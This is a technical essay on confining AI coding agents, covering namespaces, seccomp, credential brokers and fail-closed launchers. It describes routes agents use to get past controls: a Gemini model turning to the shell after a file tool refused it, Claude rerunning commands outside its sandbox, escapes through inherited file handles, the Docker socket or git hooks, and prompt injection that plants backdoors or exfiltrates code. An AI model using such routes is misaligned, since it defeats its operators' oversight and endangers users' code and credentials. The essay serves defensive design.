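The agent works in a separate copy of billing because giving it write access to Ana's working directory would let it run code as her. Git, the program that manages repositories, can run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as before a commit. If the agent could write a hook into Ana's directory, Git would run it under her ID the next time she committed something. The agent's code would then run outside its namespace without the agent having to break the isolation. With a separate copy, the agent sends its fix to the hosting service as a proposed change. Ana needs to read the change before she runs it, because build scripts and tests carry the same risk.

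The proxy also needs limits on what it forwards. NVIDIA's *best practices* for its agent sandbox, NemoClaw, describe a gateway that limits hosts, ports and HTTP methods (such as GET and POST) and, by default, blocks the addresses of cloud metadata services. On a rented cloud machine, a metadata service may give the machine's credentials to any program that requests them, so a proxy that forwarded such a request would undo much of the launcher's work.

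### Landlock, seccomp and virtual machines

Two other Linux features can restrict the session further. With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations it may perform in each. The kernel enforces this list on the process and all its descendants, which can tighten it but never loosen it. Files outside the list remain visible, but attempts to open them fail with "permission denied". Landlock is useful as a second check in case the launcher binds too large a directory by mistake, unless the launcher derives both the binds and the Landlock rules from one list and the mistake is in that list.

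Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel. A filter can check a call's number and simple arguments but can't read memory that an argument points to, so it can't tell one file name from another. Here it mainly serves to reduce how much of the kernel the agent can reach. For instance, an agent doesn't need to create user namespaces, and doing so would expose kernel code that normally only root can run. One of the calls that create namespaces, *clone3*, takes its options in a block of memory that the filter can't read, so the filter has to block that call entirely, and programs fall back on an older one.

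These measures all rely on the host's kernel, so an exploitable bug in any kernel code the agent can reach may defeat them all. gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the agent's system calls itself, and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker who takes over gVisor's kernel still has to get past the host's kernel using only that smaller set. But system calls take longer under gVisor, and some build tools don't work.

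A small virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own kernel, which the agent can corrupt without reaching the host. For the property that the agent changes only billing, the guest kernel is no longer in the TCB, but the software that runs the virtual machine is. Gondolin, a tool that runs agents this way, lists the host machine, its own host process and the emulator QEMU among the things its users must trust, and treats an escape from QEMU as a compromise of the host. The host process is trusted because it decides, file by file, what the guest sees. A virtual machine therefore replaces a very broad interface to the host with a narrower one, but the host kernel remains in the TCB.

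### Is an absent name safer than a denied one?

If Ana's agent looks for her login keys, the kernel returns an error that no such file exists. A more familiar design lets the agent see that the keys exist but denies access to them. InferNode's *From the lineage of Unix and Plan 9 comes the future* makes a strong case for keeping them out of the agent's namespace entirely. InferNode is an operating system for AI agents, descended from Plan 9, with the slogan "If you didn't grant it, it doesn't exist." On this view, an attacker who injects instructions into the agent has nothing to steal, and guardrails are unnecessary.

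The best argument for leaving a file out of the agent's mount namespace is that this hides it from every tool at once, including the shell. Pydantic, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, instead has the harness check each path before accessing the disk. The check has to recognise tricks such as ../../etc/passwd, which leads outside the permitted directory. Even a perfect check covers only the tools that call it. Gemini CLI's file tool was sound, but the model got past it by using the shell.

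An agent that is denied access also learns that there is something to look for, and Gemini CLI's model usually turned to the shell after a refusal. "No such file" may give an agent less reason to try another route, but it can also mislead an agent that is behaving well. If the failing test needs a settings file that the launcher left out, the agent may conclude that the project never had one and write its own. Kernel developers faced the same choice with Linux's new empty root. A process can open and list it like any other empty directory, but Brauner and others also discussed a variant on which every operation fails.

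The slogan is too strong, however, because a process can reach things that have no name in its namespace.

**Open files.** A process doesn't need a file's name to use it once the file is open. Viro (2026), in another reply to Ericson, points out that an open directory from a different namespace still gives access to that namespace's tree. Files also stay open when a process replaces itself with a new program, as Ke (2026) notes in *Quine*, which describes an agent built directly on Unix processes. If the launcher opened the machine's root directory and did not close it, the agent can reach every file that its user ID may read. Landlock doesn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict files that were already open. The launcher therefore has to close everything except the few handles the agent is supposed to inherit. Lutomirski (2026) adds in *Directory capability brain dump* that current directories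 and some links in /proc can provide the same kind of access.

A single socket inside the session can give the agent a great deal of authority outside it. Docker, a common program for running containers, accepts commands through a socket that appears as a file. An agent that can write to that file can make Docker start a container with the machine's whole disk mounted inside. Some Linux sockets have no file name and belong to the network namespace, so an agent with a private file tree can still reach them if the launcher lets it share Ana's network. The proxy socket also leads outside the session. Ana's other 39 repositories are absent from the session's file tree, but the namespace does not restrict access to them at the hosting service.

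**Ambient authority inside the namespace.** Every program in the session can use every name in it, including the test runner, a package's installation script and any sub-agent. capOS makes this point about Plan 9, where any process may open any path in its tree without further authorisation. Ericson argues more generally that a namespace is itself a region of ambient authority, and that moving a process to another namespace gives it a new region. Ericson would prefer processes with no namespace, which could use only the handles they were given. Lutomirski sketches directory handles with built-in limits, such as read-only access, that also apply to anything opened through them. The harness could then give a test runner read-only access to /work while keeping write access for itself. These were still proposals in July 2026.

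Leaving a resource out of the session's namespace is the better default when the session should never touch it, mainly because nobody has to foresee each way of asking for it. The builder still has to list the routes that bypass names.

### Veltro's allowlist and its proofs

Veltro, InferNode's agent, is a strong example of restricting an agent by leaving files out of its namespace. InferNode's *An agent that lives in your namespace* describes one basic operation, *restrictdir*. It takes a directory and a list of permitted entries, creates a substitute directory containing only those entries, and binds the substitute over the original. The agent cannot see anything unlisted, including files added to the system later.

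A routine called *restrictns* applies the operation in eight steps. It works through the directories for programs (/dis), devices (/dev), attached services (/n), libraries (/lib) and temporary files (/tmp), and restricts the root last. The order presumably matters, since restricting the root first could hide what the later steps need. Together, the steps hide credentials, Git's data and the source code.

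Then *verifyns* checks that certain dangerous paths are gone and that the required ones remain. Veltro also starts with fresh environment variables, no inherited open files and no access to # devices, which closes several of the routes described above.

When Veltro starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the restricted tree, and InferNode says the sub-agent can only narrow that tree further. This is better than relying on an untrusted parent to narrow its child's authority, because the child starts with at most what the parent had. However, a process that can reach a new service and is allowed to call *mount* can add that service to its tree, so the guarantee also depends on the sub-agent's connections and tools.

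InferNode's developers have checked parts of the system with three tools, which InferNode's *Formally verified. Not just claimed* describes:

| Tool | What it examines | What the developers checked |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | An abstract model of namespaces | After a parent's tree is copied for a child, a later mount in the parent doesn't appear in the child unless the child mounts it too; changes in the child don't affect the parent |
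| SPIN | A model of processes running at the same time | No deadlock, locks taken in a consistent order, no escape by moving through directories |
| CBMC | The kernel's C code | Array bounds, integer overflow and the counting of references, in 113 checks |

The published counts of states (possible configurations of the model) for these checks range from 2,035 to 3.17 billion. InferNode's page on Veltro gives 2,035 states for TLA+ and 4,830 for SPIN. Its home page gives 19.3 million for an exhaustive run and 3.17 billion for an extended one. InferNode's repository README attributes the 3.17 billion to TLA+ alone, while the project's own entry, *infernode*, in OpenSSF's register of good practice in open-source projects attributes it to all three tools together. None of these pages reconciles the figures. They may come from models of different sizes, since adding one process or mount to a model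 can multiply its states.

What the model leaves out matters more than the count. The project's OpenSSF entry reports that SPIN found three real race conditions in the kernel code, which is good evidence that the checking was worthwhile. But TLA+ and SPIN check models, and the C code could differ from them. *Formal Verification (Security Models)*, from another agent project, Moltbot, describes that project's TLA+ checks as a regression suite over a finite number of states and says they don't prove the implementation correct. InferNode also usually runs as a program on Linux, macOS or Windows, so the host's kernel stays in the TCB whatever the proofs establish.

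A proof of isolation covers how namespaces behave, but somebody still has to choose what goes into them. If a user attaches all of Ana's home directory to the agent's tree, the agent can read her keys even though all eleven properties in the TLA+ model hold. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* makes the same point about a sandboxed shell: "A bind is a grant." *Verifyns* can catch a bad grant only if the grant breaks a written rule.

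The same distinction applies to InferNode's test results. InferNode cites an evaluation by Finn in which 629 injection attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and 31 others, had a 0% success rate "cross-tool". We would expect that result when an attack needs a tool the agent doesn't have. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed with the tools the agent does have, and Ana's agent has a tool for writing to billing.

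### Three ways to supply a credential

Ana's agent needs at least two secrets from outside its namespace: a token for the code-hosting service and a key for the model provider, which bills her company for usage. The launcher can supply them in three ways.

| Design | Who can copy the secret | Where a copy works | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived secret in an environment variable or file | Every program in the session, and anyone who reads a log that contains it | Anywhere the service accepts it, with all its rights | Every program in the session |
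| Short-lived token for one task | The same programs and people | Anywhere, but only on billing and for at most 30 minutes | The token's issuer and the service that checks it |
| Credential broker | Nobody in the session | No copy leaves the broker | The broker and whatever separates it from the session |

Environment variables are settings that a process passes to the programs it starts, and they are the usual way to supply a key. Each child process gets its own copy, as Ke describes, which makes them both convenient and dangerous. When Ana's agent runs the tests, the test runner gets the token, and so does any package the tests load. An agent that prints its environment while debugging also puts the token into the model's input and probably into the transcript. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock adds that such keys often outlive the job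 and remain in memory and logs, where someone can find and reuse them. A file is a little better because programs have to read it to get the key, but every program in Ana's session has permission to do so.

If the secret is Ana's own token, with its 120 rights, then keeping the agent to billing depends on trusting the agent and everything it runs. The launcher was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

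In the second design, an issuer creates a token for this session alone. In Silverlock's model, the token records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and it expires no later than the end of the task. Any program in the session can still steal the token, but the thief gets only two rights for the rest of the 30 minutes. This design adds the issuer to the TCB, and the issuer needs a more powerful credential than any token it creates. A GitHub app, for example, requests its tokens with a private key that can be used to get a token for any repository where the app is installed. The session must not have access to that key.

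### Tokens bound to a key

Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens: whoever has one can use it, as with cash. Two standards make a stolen token useless by itself.

Under RFC 9449 (DPoP), the client generates a private key for signing and a public key for checking its signatures. The issuer puts a hash of the public key into the token. With every request, the client sends the token and a freshly signed proof that includes the HTTP method, the URL and the time. The service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. Someone who copied only the token can't produce a valid proof.

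RFC 8705 achieves a similar result through the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate when it connects and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. If a proxy opens its own connection to the service, the proxy has to hold the private key.

Silverlock notes that a DPoP proof does not cover the request's body or its query parameters (the part of a web address after the question mark). A harmless request and a harmful one that differ only in those parts need the same proof. A trusted component therefore has to finalize the whole request, decide whether to allow it, and send exactly what it approved.

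Both standards also shift what must be protected from the token to the private key. In Silverlock's model, the harness holds the key and the language model never sees it, so a stranger can't use a token that the language model repeats. But in Ana's session the harness is untrusted and runs under the same user ID as the agent's shell commands. A hostile package that can read the token can probably read the key too, and with both it can use the token. Binding helps against theft from inside the session only if the key is somewhere the session can't read, such as a security chip or a separate process. Even then, a program that can request signatures may collect proofs for later use. DPoP lets a service counter this by requiring each proof to include a value the service has just issued.

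### Factotum and the credential broker

A separate process that holds the key can hold every other secret too. Plan 9 did this with *factotum*, a program that keeps a user's keys and carries out authentication for other programs. To log in to a server, for example, a mail reader opens a file that factotum provides and relays messages between factotum and the server. When the exchange succeeds, the mail reader has a working connection without ever having received the password. A user can also mark a key so that factotum requires confirmation each time a program tries to use it.

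The mail reader can relay these messages safely because the protocols are challenge and response. The server asks a question that only the holder of the key can answer, and the answer doesn't reveal the key. Web services mostly work differently. The client sends the token itself, so a program that relayed the broker's message would have the token. A modern broker therefore has to send the request to the service itself. In Ana's session this job fits naturally into the proxy:

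1. Git, inside the session, sends its request to the proxy without any credential.
2. The proxy identifies the session from the socket on which the request arrived.
3. It checks the request against the session's two rights. Git's web protocol makes this fairly easy, because the address names the repository and ends differently for fetching and for sending changes.
4. It removes any credential that the session supplied, adds the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
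5. It returns the service's answer.

To do this, the proxy has to read the requests, so it can see and alter all the traffic it handles. It therefore belongs in the TCB, along with the code that interprets web requests, which has a long history of subtle bugs. Finer rules also require harder checks. To let the agent write to one branch of billing but not another, the proxy has to parse the body of Git's request, because the URL doesn't name the branch.

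Other designs put the broker in different places. *Agyn*, a platform for running agents (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026), puts each tool server in its own container and gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually the tool server's. The agent runs in another container, with separate files and processes, and can call the tool but can't read the tool's secret. Benkovich and Valkov contrast this with *kagent*, another platform, which places the model provider's credentials in environment variables. InferNode attaches the language model as a set of files. Veltro writes a prompt to one file and reads the answer from another, and a service outside Veltro's namespace can hold the provider's key.

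### Misuse through the broker

A broker prevents the agent from obtaining the secret, but the agent can still use the secret for as long as the broker accepts its requests. If injected text causes Ana's agent to put a backdoor in billing, the broker forwards the change because the agent is permitted to make changes to that repository. The agent can also run up a large bill with the model's provider without having the key.

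A broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, so other programs can trick it into misusing its authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* argues that tool servers for agents have brought this failure back on a large scale. The danger is greatest when one broker holds Ana's full token and serves several sessions. If it checks only that a request comes from one of her sessions, an agent working on billing can use it to reach the other 39 repositories. The broker has to keep each session's rights separate and check every request against the rights of the session that sent it.

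 A separate broker process for each session avoids most of this, because each one then needs only that session's short list.

The proxy's list of permitted hosts can also mislead people about where data can go. Suppose a stranger's text contains a token for the stranger's own account at the same hosting service, with an instruction to upload billing's code to that account. The host is on the list, so a proxy that checks only hosts allows the upload, even though the upload doesn't use Ana's credential. The proxy can stop this version of the attack by removing credentials that come from inside the session, or more reliably by checking the repository as well as the host.

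Silverlock suggests narrowing an agent's rights during a session. In one example, a finance agent reads a company's ledgers and then posts a summary to a messaging channel. Before the agent receives the ledger data, the system closes its routes to outside companies for the rest of the task, leaving only the approved channel open. This limits where the agent can send what it has read, though the summary can still contain more than it should.

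The second and third designs work well together. Instead of Ana's own token, the broker can hold one that the issuer made for this session, with read and write on billing and a 30-minute life. The hosting service then checks the same limits as the broker, and a bug in the broker exposes 2 rights instead of 120.

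## Fail-closed construction

Building Ana's session takes perhaps a dozen operations, and any of them can fail. The disk may be full, the token service may not respond, or the kernel may lack a feature the launcher needs. A launcher is fail-closed if none of the agent's instructions run until every required restriction is in place and checked, and if any error, timeout or ambiguous result ends the launch. Everything the harness does during startup counts as an instruction, including loading plugins and reading settings files in billing, because a stranger may have written those files.

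Whether a launcher fails closed can depend on how its developer writes one comparison. Suppose a check can return "allowed", "denied", or nothing because a service timed out. A launcher that stops only when the answer is "denied" will carry on after a timeout, while one that stops unless the answer is "allowed" will not. The two behave identically whenever the service works, so an operator can't tell from ordinary use which one they have.

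### Fail-open, silent downgrade and default-deny

A fail-open launcher goes ahead even when it cannot apply a restriction. Codex CLI can do this with rules that a company sets on OpenAI's servers for its developers' copies of Codex, such as a ban on switching off the sandbox. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex looks for a valid cached copy of these rules and fetches them if it finds none. If the fetch fails or times out, Codex continues without them. The January 2026 change that introduced the fetch, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, lists a switch to fail-closed as future work. Another version of the code, in *Add granular metrics for cloud requirements load*, contains the error message "failed to load your workspace-managed config", so some versions may behave differently from the documentation. An administrator can avoid the problem by putting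 the same rules in a file on each machine, which Codex reads without a network.

In a silent downgrade, the launcher applies a weaker restriction than intended and reports success. Landlock makes this easy because Linux's developers added its features over several years. The first version restricts file access, the fourth adds TCP ports, and the sixth adds signals and certain sockets between processes. On an older kernel, a launcher that requests all of these but applies only those the kernel supports would restrict which files Ana's agent can access but let it use any port.

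Default-deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", is a rule about permissions and doesn't determine what happens when the launcher can't read its list of permissions. A launcher that allows only a list of permitted hosts is default-deny, but if it starts the agent without network restrictions whenever that list is unreadable, it is also fail-open.

### The launch as a state machine

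A launch can be written as five states, with one way forward from each and one way out.

```
launch(request):
    on any error, timeout or unclear answer before START:
        kill the child
        undo everything on the clean-up list, newest entry first
        pass unfinished entries to the termination and revocation services
        report the failure and exit

    PREPARE:
        authenticate the request and derive the plan
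        write "session 71 is starting" to a journal on disk
        list "kill the child";               create the child, blocked
        list "delete the copy";              copy the billing repository
        list "cancel session 71's tokens";   request a token for session 71

    RESTRICT:
        list "remove mounts and network rule"
        give the child its namespaces, mounts, network rule and call filter

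    VERIFY:
        test what the child and the token can reach
        require that the result equals the plan

    COMMIT:
        require the termination, revocation and audit services to accept session 71
        drop privilege permanently

    START:
        unblock the child, which then runs the harness
```

The child process has so far run only the launcher's own code, and it waits to read a "go" message from a pipe, a one-way channel between processes. If the launcher crashes, the pipe closes and the read returns no data. The child must then exit, because if it treated any return from the read as a "go" message, it would start the agent after a failed launch.

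The launcher adds each clean-up entry to the list before taking the action that the entry undoes. If the token service creates a token but its reply is lost, the launcher times out without receiving the token's value. The clean-up entry is already on the list, so the launcher can still have the service cancel everything issued for session 71. Clean-up kills the child process before removing anything, because removing the network rule first would briefly leave a live process unrestricted.

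| State | Possible failure | Clean-up | What must not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The token request times out | Kill the child, cancel the session's tokens, delete the copy | A minted token that nobody knows about |
| Restrict | The kernel rejects the network rule | The same, after removing mounts and any rules already in place | A mounted directory or an open route to the proxy |
| Verify | The token turns out to reach two repositories | The same | The token, even though it works |
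| Commit | The termination service doesn't accept the session, or the launcher can't drop its privilege | The same, and withdraw the session from any service that accepted it | A session that no service can end |
| Start | The harness's program file is missing | The termination and revocation services clean up, because the launcher no longer can | A half-started process and its live token |

The launcher must commit only after verification because clean-up often needs privilege. Before it commits, it can undo its own work. Afterwards it cannot remove a mount or kill a process under another user ID, so it must keep its privilege until other services have taken over the clean-up list.

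Verification works best as a test run inside the child before the harness starts. The launcher's code in the child tries to open Ana's home directory and to contact a forbidden host, and both attempts should fail. But if the network is down, every connection fails, so the network test passes even if the forbidden host isn't blocked. Each attempt that should fail therefore needs to be paired with one that should succeed, such as a connection to the code-hosting service. Veltro's *verifyns* pairs its file path checks this way.

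### A token without a network rule

Suppose the launcher gets a token for Ana at 10:00 that is valid until 10:30. It then tries to install the kernel rule that confines the child to the proxy, but the call fails because last night's update removed a module. The session now has a working token, a copy of billing and a process with no limit on where it can send data.

A fail-open launcher would log a warning and start the agent. The agent would still have only two rights at the hosting service, but it could upload the code in billing to any address on the internet.

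If the network rule fails, a fail-closed launcher kills the child process, asks the issuer to cancel the token, erases its own copy of the token and deletes the copy of billing. It then tells Ana that the rule failed and that no agent ran. The message must not include the token, which is easy to leak this way if the launcher prints its whole state on failure.

If the issuer doesn't answer the cancellation request either, the token stays valid until 10:30. The child never received it, so the remaining danger is a copy in the launcher's memory or logs. The revocation service keeps trying to cancel the token, and Ana can start again under a new session number.

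Doing the steps in a better order would have prevented most of this. The launcher can remove the network rule, which exists only on Ana's machine, but the token exists at another company. The launcher should therefore request the token after applying the local restrictions but before verification, which has to establish which repositories the token reaches.

Clean-up code doesn't run if someone kills the launcher outright or the power fails. Linux discards a private mount namespace once nothing uses it, and the next launch uses the journal to look for other leftovers. Two coding agents can leave changes behind in this way. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain settings files that don't exist yet by putting empty read-only placeholders in their place. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session before it can remove them, later sessions keep making them read-only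 and can't save the user's settings. On Windows, Gemini CLI's sandbox lowers the "integrity level" of files it needs to write to, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* notes that the change lasts beyond the session until somebody resets it. The placeholders obstruct Ana without giving an agent any access, but a leftover token or mount could give an agent access without obstructing her.

### Sandlock

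Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for commands that AI agents run on a developer's machine. Published in May 2026, it needs no root privilege, and its start-up follows a fixed order:

1. The parent process creates a child.
2. Sandlock applies Landlock rules to the child, limiting the files, TCP ports and other processes it can reach.
3. It adds a seccomp filter, which blocks some system calls and forwards others to a supervisor in the parent.
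4. The child waits until the parent signals that the supervisor is attached.
5. The child runs the command.

The wait in step 4 ensures that none of the command's code runs before the supervisor is ready. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on values known only at run time, such as the address a program tries to connect to. It copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it approved the program's own call instead, another thread could change the address between the check and the connection.

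Sandlock decides everything it can in the kernel before the command starts, and sends only the remaining decisions to the supervisor. If neither can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. For example, a developer can have the supervisor inspect a new program's arguments before the program starts. To do this safely, Sandlock freezes every process that could change those arguments in memory. On machines that don't allow this, Sandlock blocks the program from starting.

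It also does not run on kernels that lack Landlock version 6, so it requires Linux 6.12 or later. This prevents the silent downgrade described above but excludes machines with older kernels. A separate command lists the features the kernel supports, so an administrator can check compatibility before a developer's launch fails.

Sandlock consists of about 7,000 lines of Rust and adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. On the same laptop, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. Sandlock's low startup time makes it practical to build a fresh sandbox for each command, and to throw away a failed one and try again. However, 7,000 lines is more than one person could review in an afternoon, and Sandlock presumably relies on libraries outside that count.

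Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, most of them in pairs, and all ten came out as the rules required. Reads and writes succeeded inside the permitted directories and failed outside them, Sandlock allowed a connection to a permitted host and refused one to another host, and the limits on processes and memory held. None of the checks made the sandbox itself fail, for example by killing the supervisor during start-up, so the evidence for fail-closed behaviour comes from the design.

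Wang and Zheng also treat the kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that embeds Sandlock as trusted, and confine only the commands that software runs. Ana's launcher can't treat the agent software as trusted, so it would have to put the whole harness in the child. Because Sandlock works without root, the child keeps Ana's user ID. For hostile programs from different customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead.

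### When a coding agent cannot build its sandbox

The three coding agents in Li and colleagues' experiments all offer a sandbox. Their official documentation describes different responses when it can't start.

| Product and date of documentation | Sandbox by default? | If the sandbox can't start | Setting that enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | Commands run without it | *failIfUnavailable* makes Claude Code exit at start-up |
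| Codex CLI, June 2026 | Yes | Codex shows a warning at start-up | *allowed_sandbox_modes* can forbid full access |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | No | Gemini CLI exits with error code 44 | None needed once the user has turned the sandbox on |

Claude Code fails open unless someone turns on *failIfUnavailable*. In May 2026, Anthropic described the default as showing a warning and then running commands unsandboxed. The October wording omits the warning. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so turning on *failIfUnavailable* there prevents it from starting.

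A command can also fail inside a working sandbox. Claude may then ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, it does so without asking the user. Setting *allowUnsandboxedCommands* to false disables these retries. Anthropic notes that a user needs both settings, because disabling retries doesn't help if the sandbox never started. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools and the extra tool servers on the user's machine run outside it, so the launcher would need to confine the entire program for Ana's session.

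On Linux, Codex relies on bubblewrap, a small program that builds namespaces. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses a bundled helper. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a start-up warning both in that case and when the helper can't create a user namespace, but doesn't say whether commands then run. On Windows, two user reports from August 2026 describe fail-closed behaviour. In *Codex Desktop for Windows*, which Codex wrote for a user, even a harmless read-only command never started because the sandbox's setup had failed.

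If a container blocks the sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to let the container provide the isolation and run Codex inside it with full access. This is a downgrade, but the user has to choose it. An administrator can forbid full access with *allowed_sandbox_modes*, in which case Codex falls back to a permitted mode and notifies the user.

Google's *Troubleshooting guide* lists Gemini CLI's exit code for errors in Docker, Podman (a similar program) or the macOS sandbox. Gemini CLI uses a sandbox only if the user asks for one, so a user who forgets runs without a sandbox and sees no error. Individual accounts lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, and Google directs those users to a newer family of products called Antigravity.

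Each of these products fails closed in some places and open in others, so a security reviewer has to check each restriction separately. Codex can send requests for extra permissions to an AI reviewer, and if the AI reviewer crashes, times out or gives an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run. But Codex carries on when it can't fetch the company's rules. Claude Code can hide a credential from commands by showing them a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value in outgoing requests. If the user hasn't set up the proxy to do this, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails without exposing the credential. But if the user gives a pattern to find the secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable.

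### Is refusing to start always safe?

Refusing is safer because an agent that never starts has no effects, so it can't change the wrong repository or leak anything. Ana loses some time if the launcher refuses by mistake, but her code may be exposed if it proceeds by mistake. As with fail-safe defaults, she is also much more likely to notice a mistaken refusal than a mistaken launch.

If a launcher drops a restriction whenever a service is unreachable, an attacker can remove the restriction by making the service unreachable. A developer who wants to escape the company's rules for Codex could presumably delete the cached copy of the rules and block the server that supplies them. Estimates of how often components fail by accident don't account for such deliberate failures.

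This argument works for properties that forbid something, such as "the agent changes no repository other than billing". Computer scientists call these safety properties. A program that does nothing satisfies all of them, and so does a failed launch if it leaves no token or mount behind. Refusing to launch can, however, violate a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually.

Failing closed reduces availability, because every required step is another way for the launch to fail. If a launch has 12 steps and each works 99.9% of the time, about 1.2% of launches fail. For a company with 200 launches a day, that is two or three failures a day. If the failures are independent, retrying each failed launch once from the beginning reduces this to about one failure every five weeks. Retrying doesn't help with a missing package or a removed kernel module, which causes a failure every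 time. For those problems, the launcher should be able to check the machine in advance, as Sandlock can, and should give an error message that names the missing part.

The fix can also make the machine less secure. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop most programs from creating user namespaces, which prevents bubblewrap from working. OpenAI gives a command that lifts this limit for every program on the machine. Anthropic instead recommends a rule that exempts only bubblewrap, which is the better fix for Ana.

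Refusing to launch is safer than running a weakened session only if Ana doesn't then start the agent by hand, without the sandbox. Started that way, the agent has all 120 of her rights and no network rule. The session that failed at 10:00 would also have had no network rule, but only 2 rights. By a crude count of rights, refusal does more harm than the weakened session if Ana starts the agent by hand after more than one in 60 refusals.

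People do react this way. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, its users had to either approve nearly every command or give it full access. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, a user who had already repaired and reinstalled Codex reports that ordinary sandboxed commands fail while commands with elevated permissions still work. That user could get back to work by running commands with elevated permissions. Antigravity users in a Google forum thread titled *Windows* describe commands that fail because the sandbox program is missing, and one of them traces the problem to strict mode being on. The documentation of Bike4Mind, another product with a command sandbox, suggests that users who are missing the program that relays network traffic either install it or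 turn network filtering off.

These cases show that a company has to control ways of bypassing the launcher as well as the launcher itself. If Ana's full token isn't on her machine in a form that an agent can read, she gains much less by starting the agent by hand. The cases don't justify an automatic downgrade, which would give every session the weaker protection and which an attacker could trigger.

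**Agents whose absence does harm.** Suppose a company relies on an agent to restart failed servers at night. If the launch fails and the agent doesn't start, the servers stay down. This violates the liveness property the company wants, which is that failed servers eventually get restarted. Starting the agent without restrictions could be worse, since it can presumably stop servers as well as restart them.

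The company can prepare a fallback that is itself fail-closed. The launcher might call an engineer and try a narrower session that can read the servers' logs but not change anything. This session has its own plan, which the launcher verifies in full. The company can also start each night's session in the afternoon, when people are there to fix a failed launch. A similar choice comes up during a session if a service can't reach its list of revoked credentials.

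### Explicit exceptions

Sometimes a session has to run without one of its restrictions. The billing tests may need Docker, for instance, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. A launcher can allow this and remain fail-closed if the exception changes the plan but not the check. An authorized person removes one named restriction from one session, with a reason and an expiry. The launcher writes this to the session's record, builds the amended plan and verifies it as strictly as any other. If a different restriction fails, the launcher still stops the launch.

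Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running Claude Code on sensitive projects, makes exceptions to the sandbox hard to overlook. A status line always shows whether the sandbox is on. When Claude asks to run a command outside it, a banner appears above the prompt where the user must approve the command. A standing exception lets *gh*, GitHub's command-line program, run outside the sandbox so that it can read its own token. The sandbox and a separate rule for Claude's file tools keep everything else from reading that token.

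A standing exception is easier to review than a series of prompts, because somebody can read it before any agent starts. But it can allow much more than it appears to. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command runs a script in the working directory, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. Users, however, approve nearly all prompts. Magpie's prompts and Claude Code's retries also let the agent ask for the exception, sometimes because of text that a stranger wrote. In Ana's session, only Ana or an administrator should be able to request an exception, only before the launch and never for a restriction that protects the other 39 repositories.

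## Giving up privilege before the agent runs

Ana's launcher runs as root while it builds her session, but an agent that is fixing a test needs none of root's privilege. Privilege disposal means giving up privilege permanently, so that the process can't regain it whatever code it runs next. A process can also lower its privilege temporarily. That is useful inside the launcher, but it doesn't protect Ana from the agent, because the agent could raise the privilege again.

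Two processes have to give up their privilege. The child that is waiting to run the harness should do it at the end of the Restrict state, so that the tests in Verify run with the agent's own rights. The launcher does it at Commit. The child needs more care, because the harness takes over that process and inherits any privilege the child still has.

### Lowering privilege and disposing of it

The kernel actually keeps three user IDs for each process. It uses the *effective* ID for most access decisions. The *real* ID records who owns the process, and the *saved* ID holds an earlier ID that the process may return to. Suppose Ana's ID is 1000 and the launcher has reserved 1500 for this session:

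| Stage | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the session | 0 (root) | 0 | 0 |
| Lowered, to open a directory that Ana named | 0 | 1000 | 0 |
| Disposed | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |

While the launcher's effective ID is 1000, the kernel checks Ana's rights instead of root's, which keeps the launcher from becoming her confused deputy. The launcher then copies root's ID, 0, back into the effective ID and continues. If it started the harness without disposing of root, the agent could do the same. Disposal prevents this by leaving no ID of 0 for the agent to copy.

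### What the process has to shed

A Linux process carries privilege in several places besides its user IDs, and it can clear some of them only while it is still root. A safe order is:

1. *Open files and sockets.* Close everything except the handles that the agent should inherit.
2. *Environment variables.* Start from an empty list and add the few that the harness needs. The launcher's own environment might contain its credential for the token issuer.
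3. *Keyrings.* The kernel can hold keys for a process in a session keyring, which passes to its children and to any program it starts. Switch to an empty one.
4. *The capability bounding set.* This set limits which of root's capabilities the process can gain by starting another program. Removing entries requires a capability called CAP_SETPCAP, so it has to happen before the process stops being root.
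5. *Supplementary groups.* These are extra groups whose files the process may use. On many machines, membership of the "docker" group is enough to command Docker. Only root can change the list.
6. *Group IDs.* Set the real, effective and saved group IDs to the session's own group.
7. *User IDs.* Set all three to 1500.
8. *The other capability sets.* Clear whatever is left in them.
9. *The no_new_privs flag.* Set it, so that starting a program can't grant new privilege.
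10. *Test.* Confirm that the privilege has gone, and only then run the harness.

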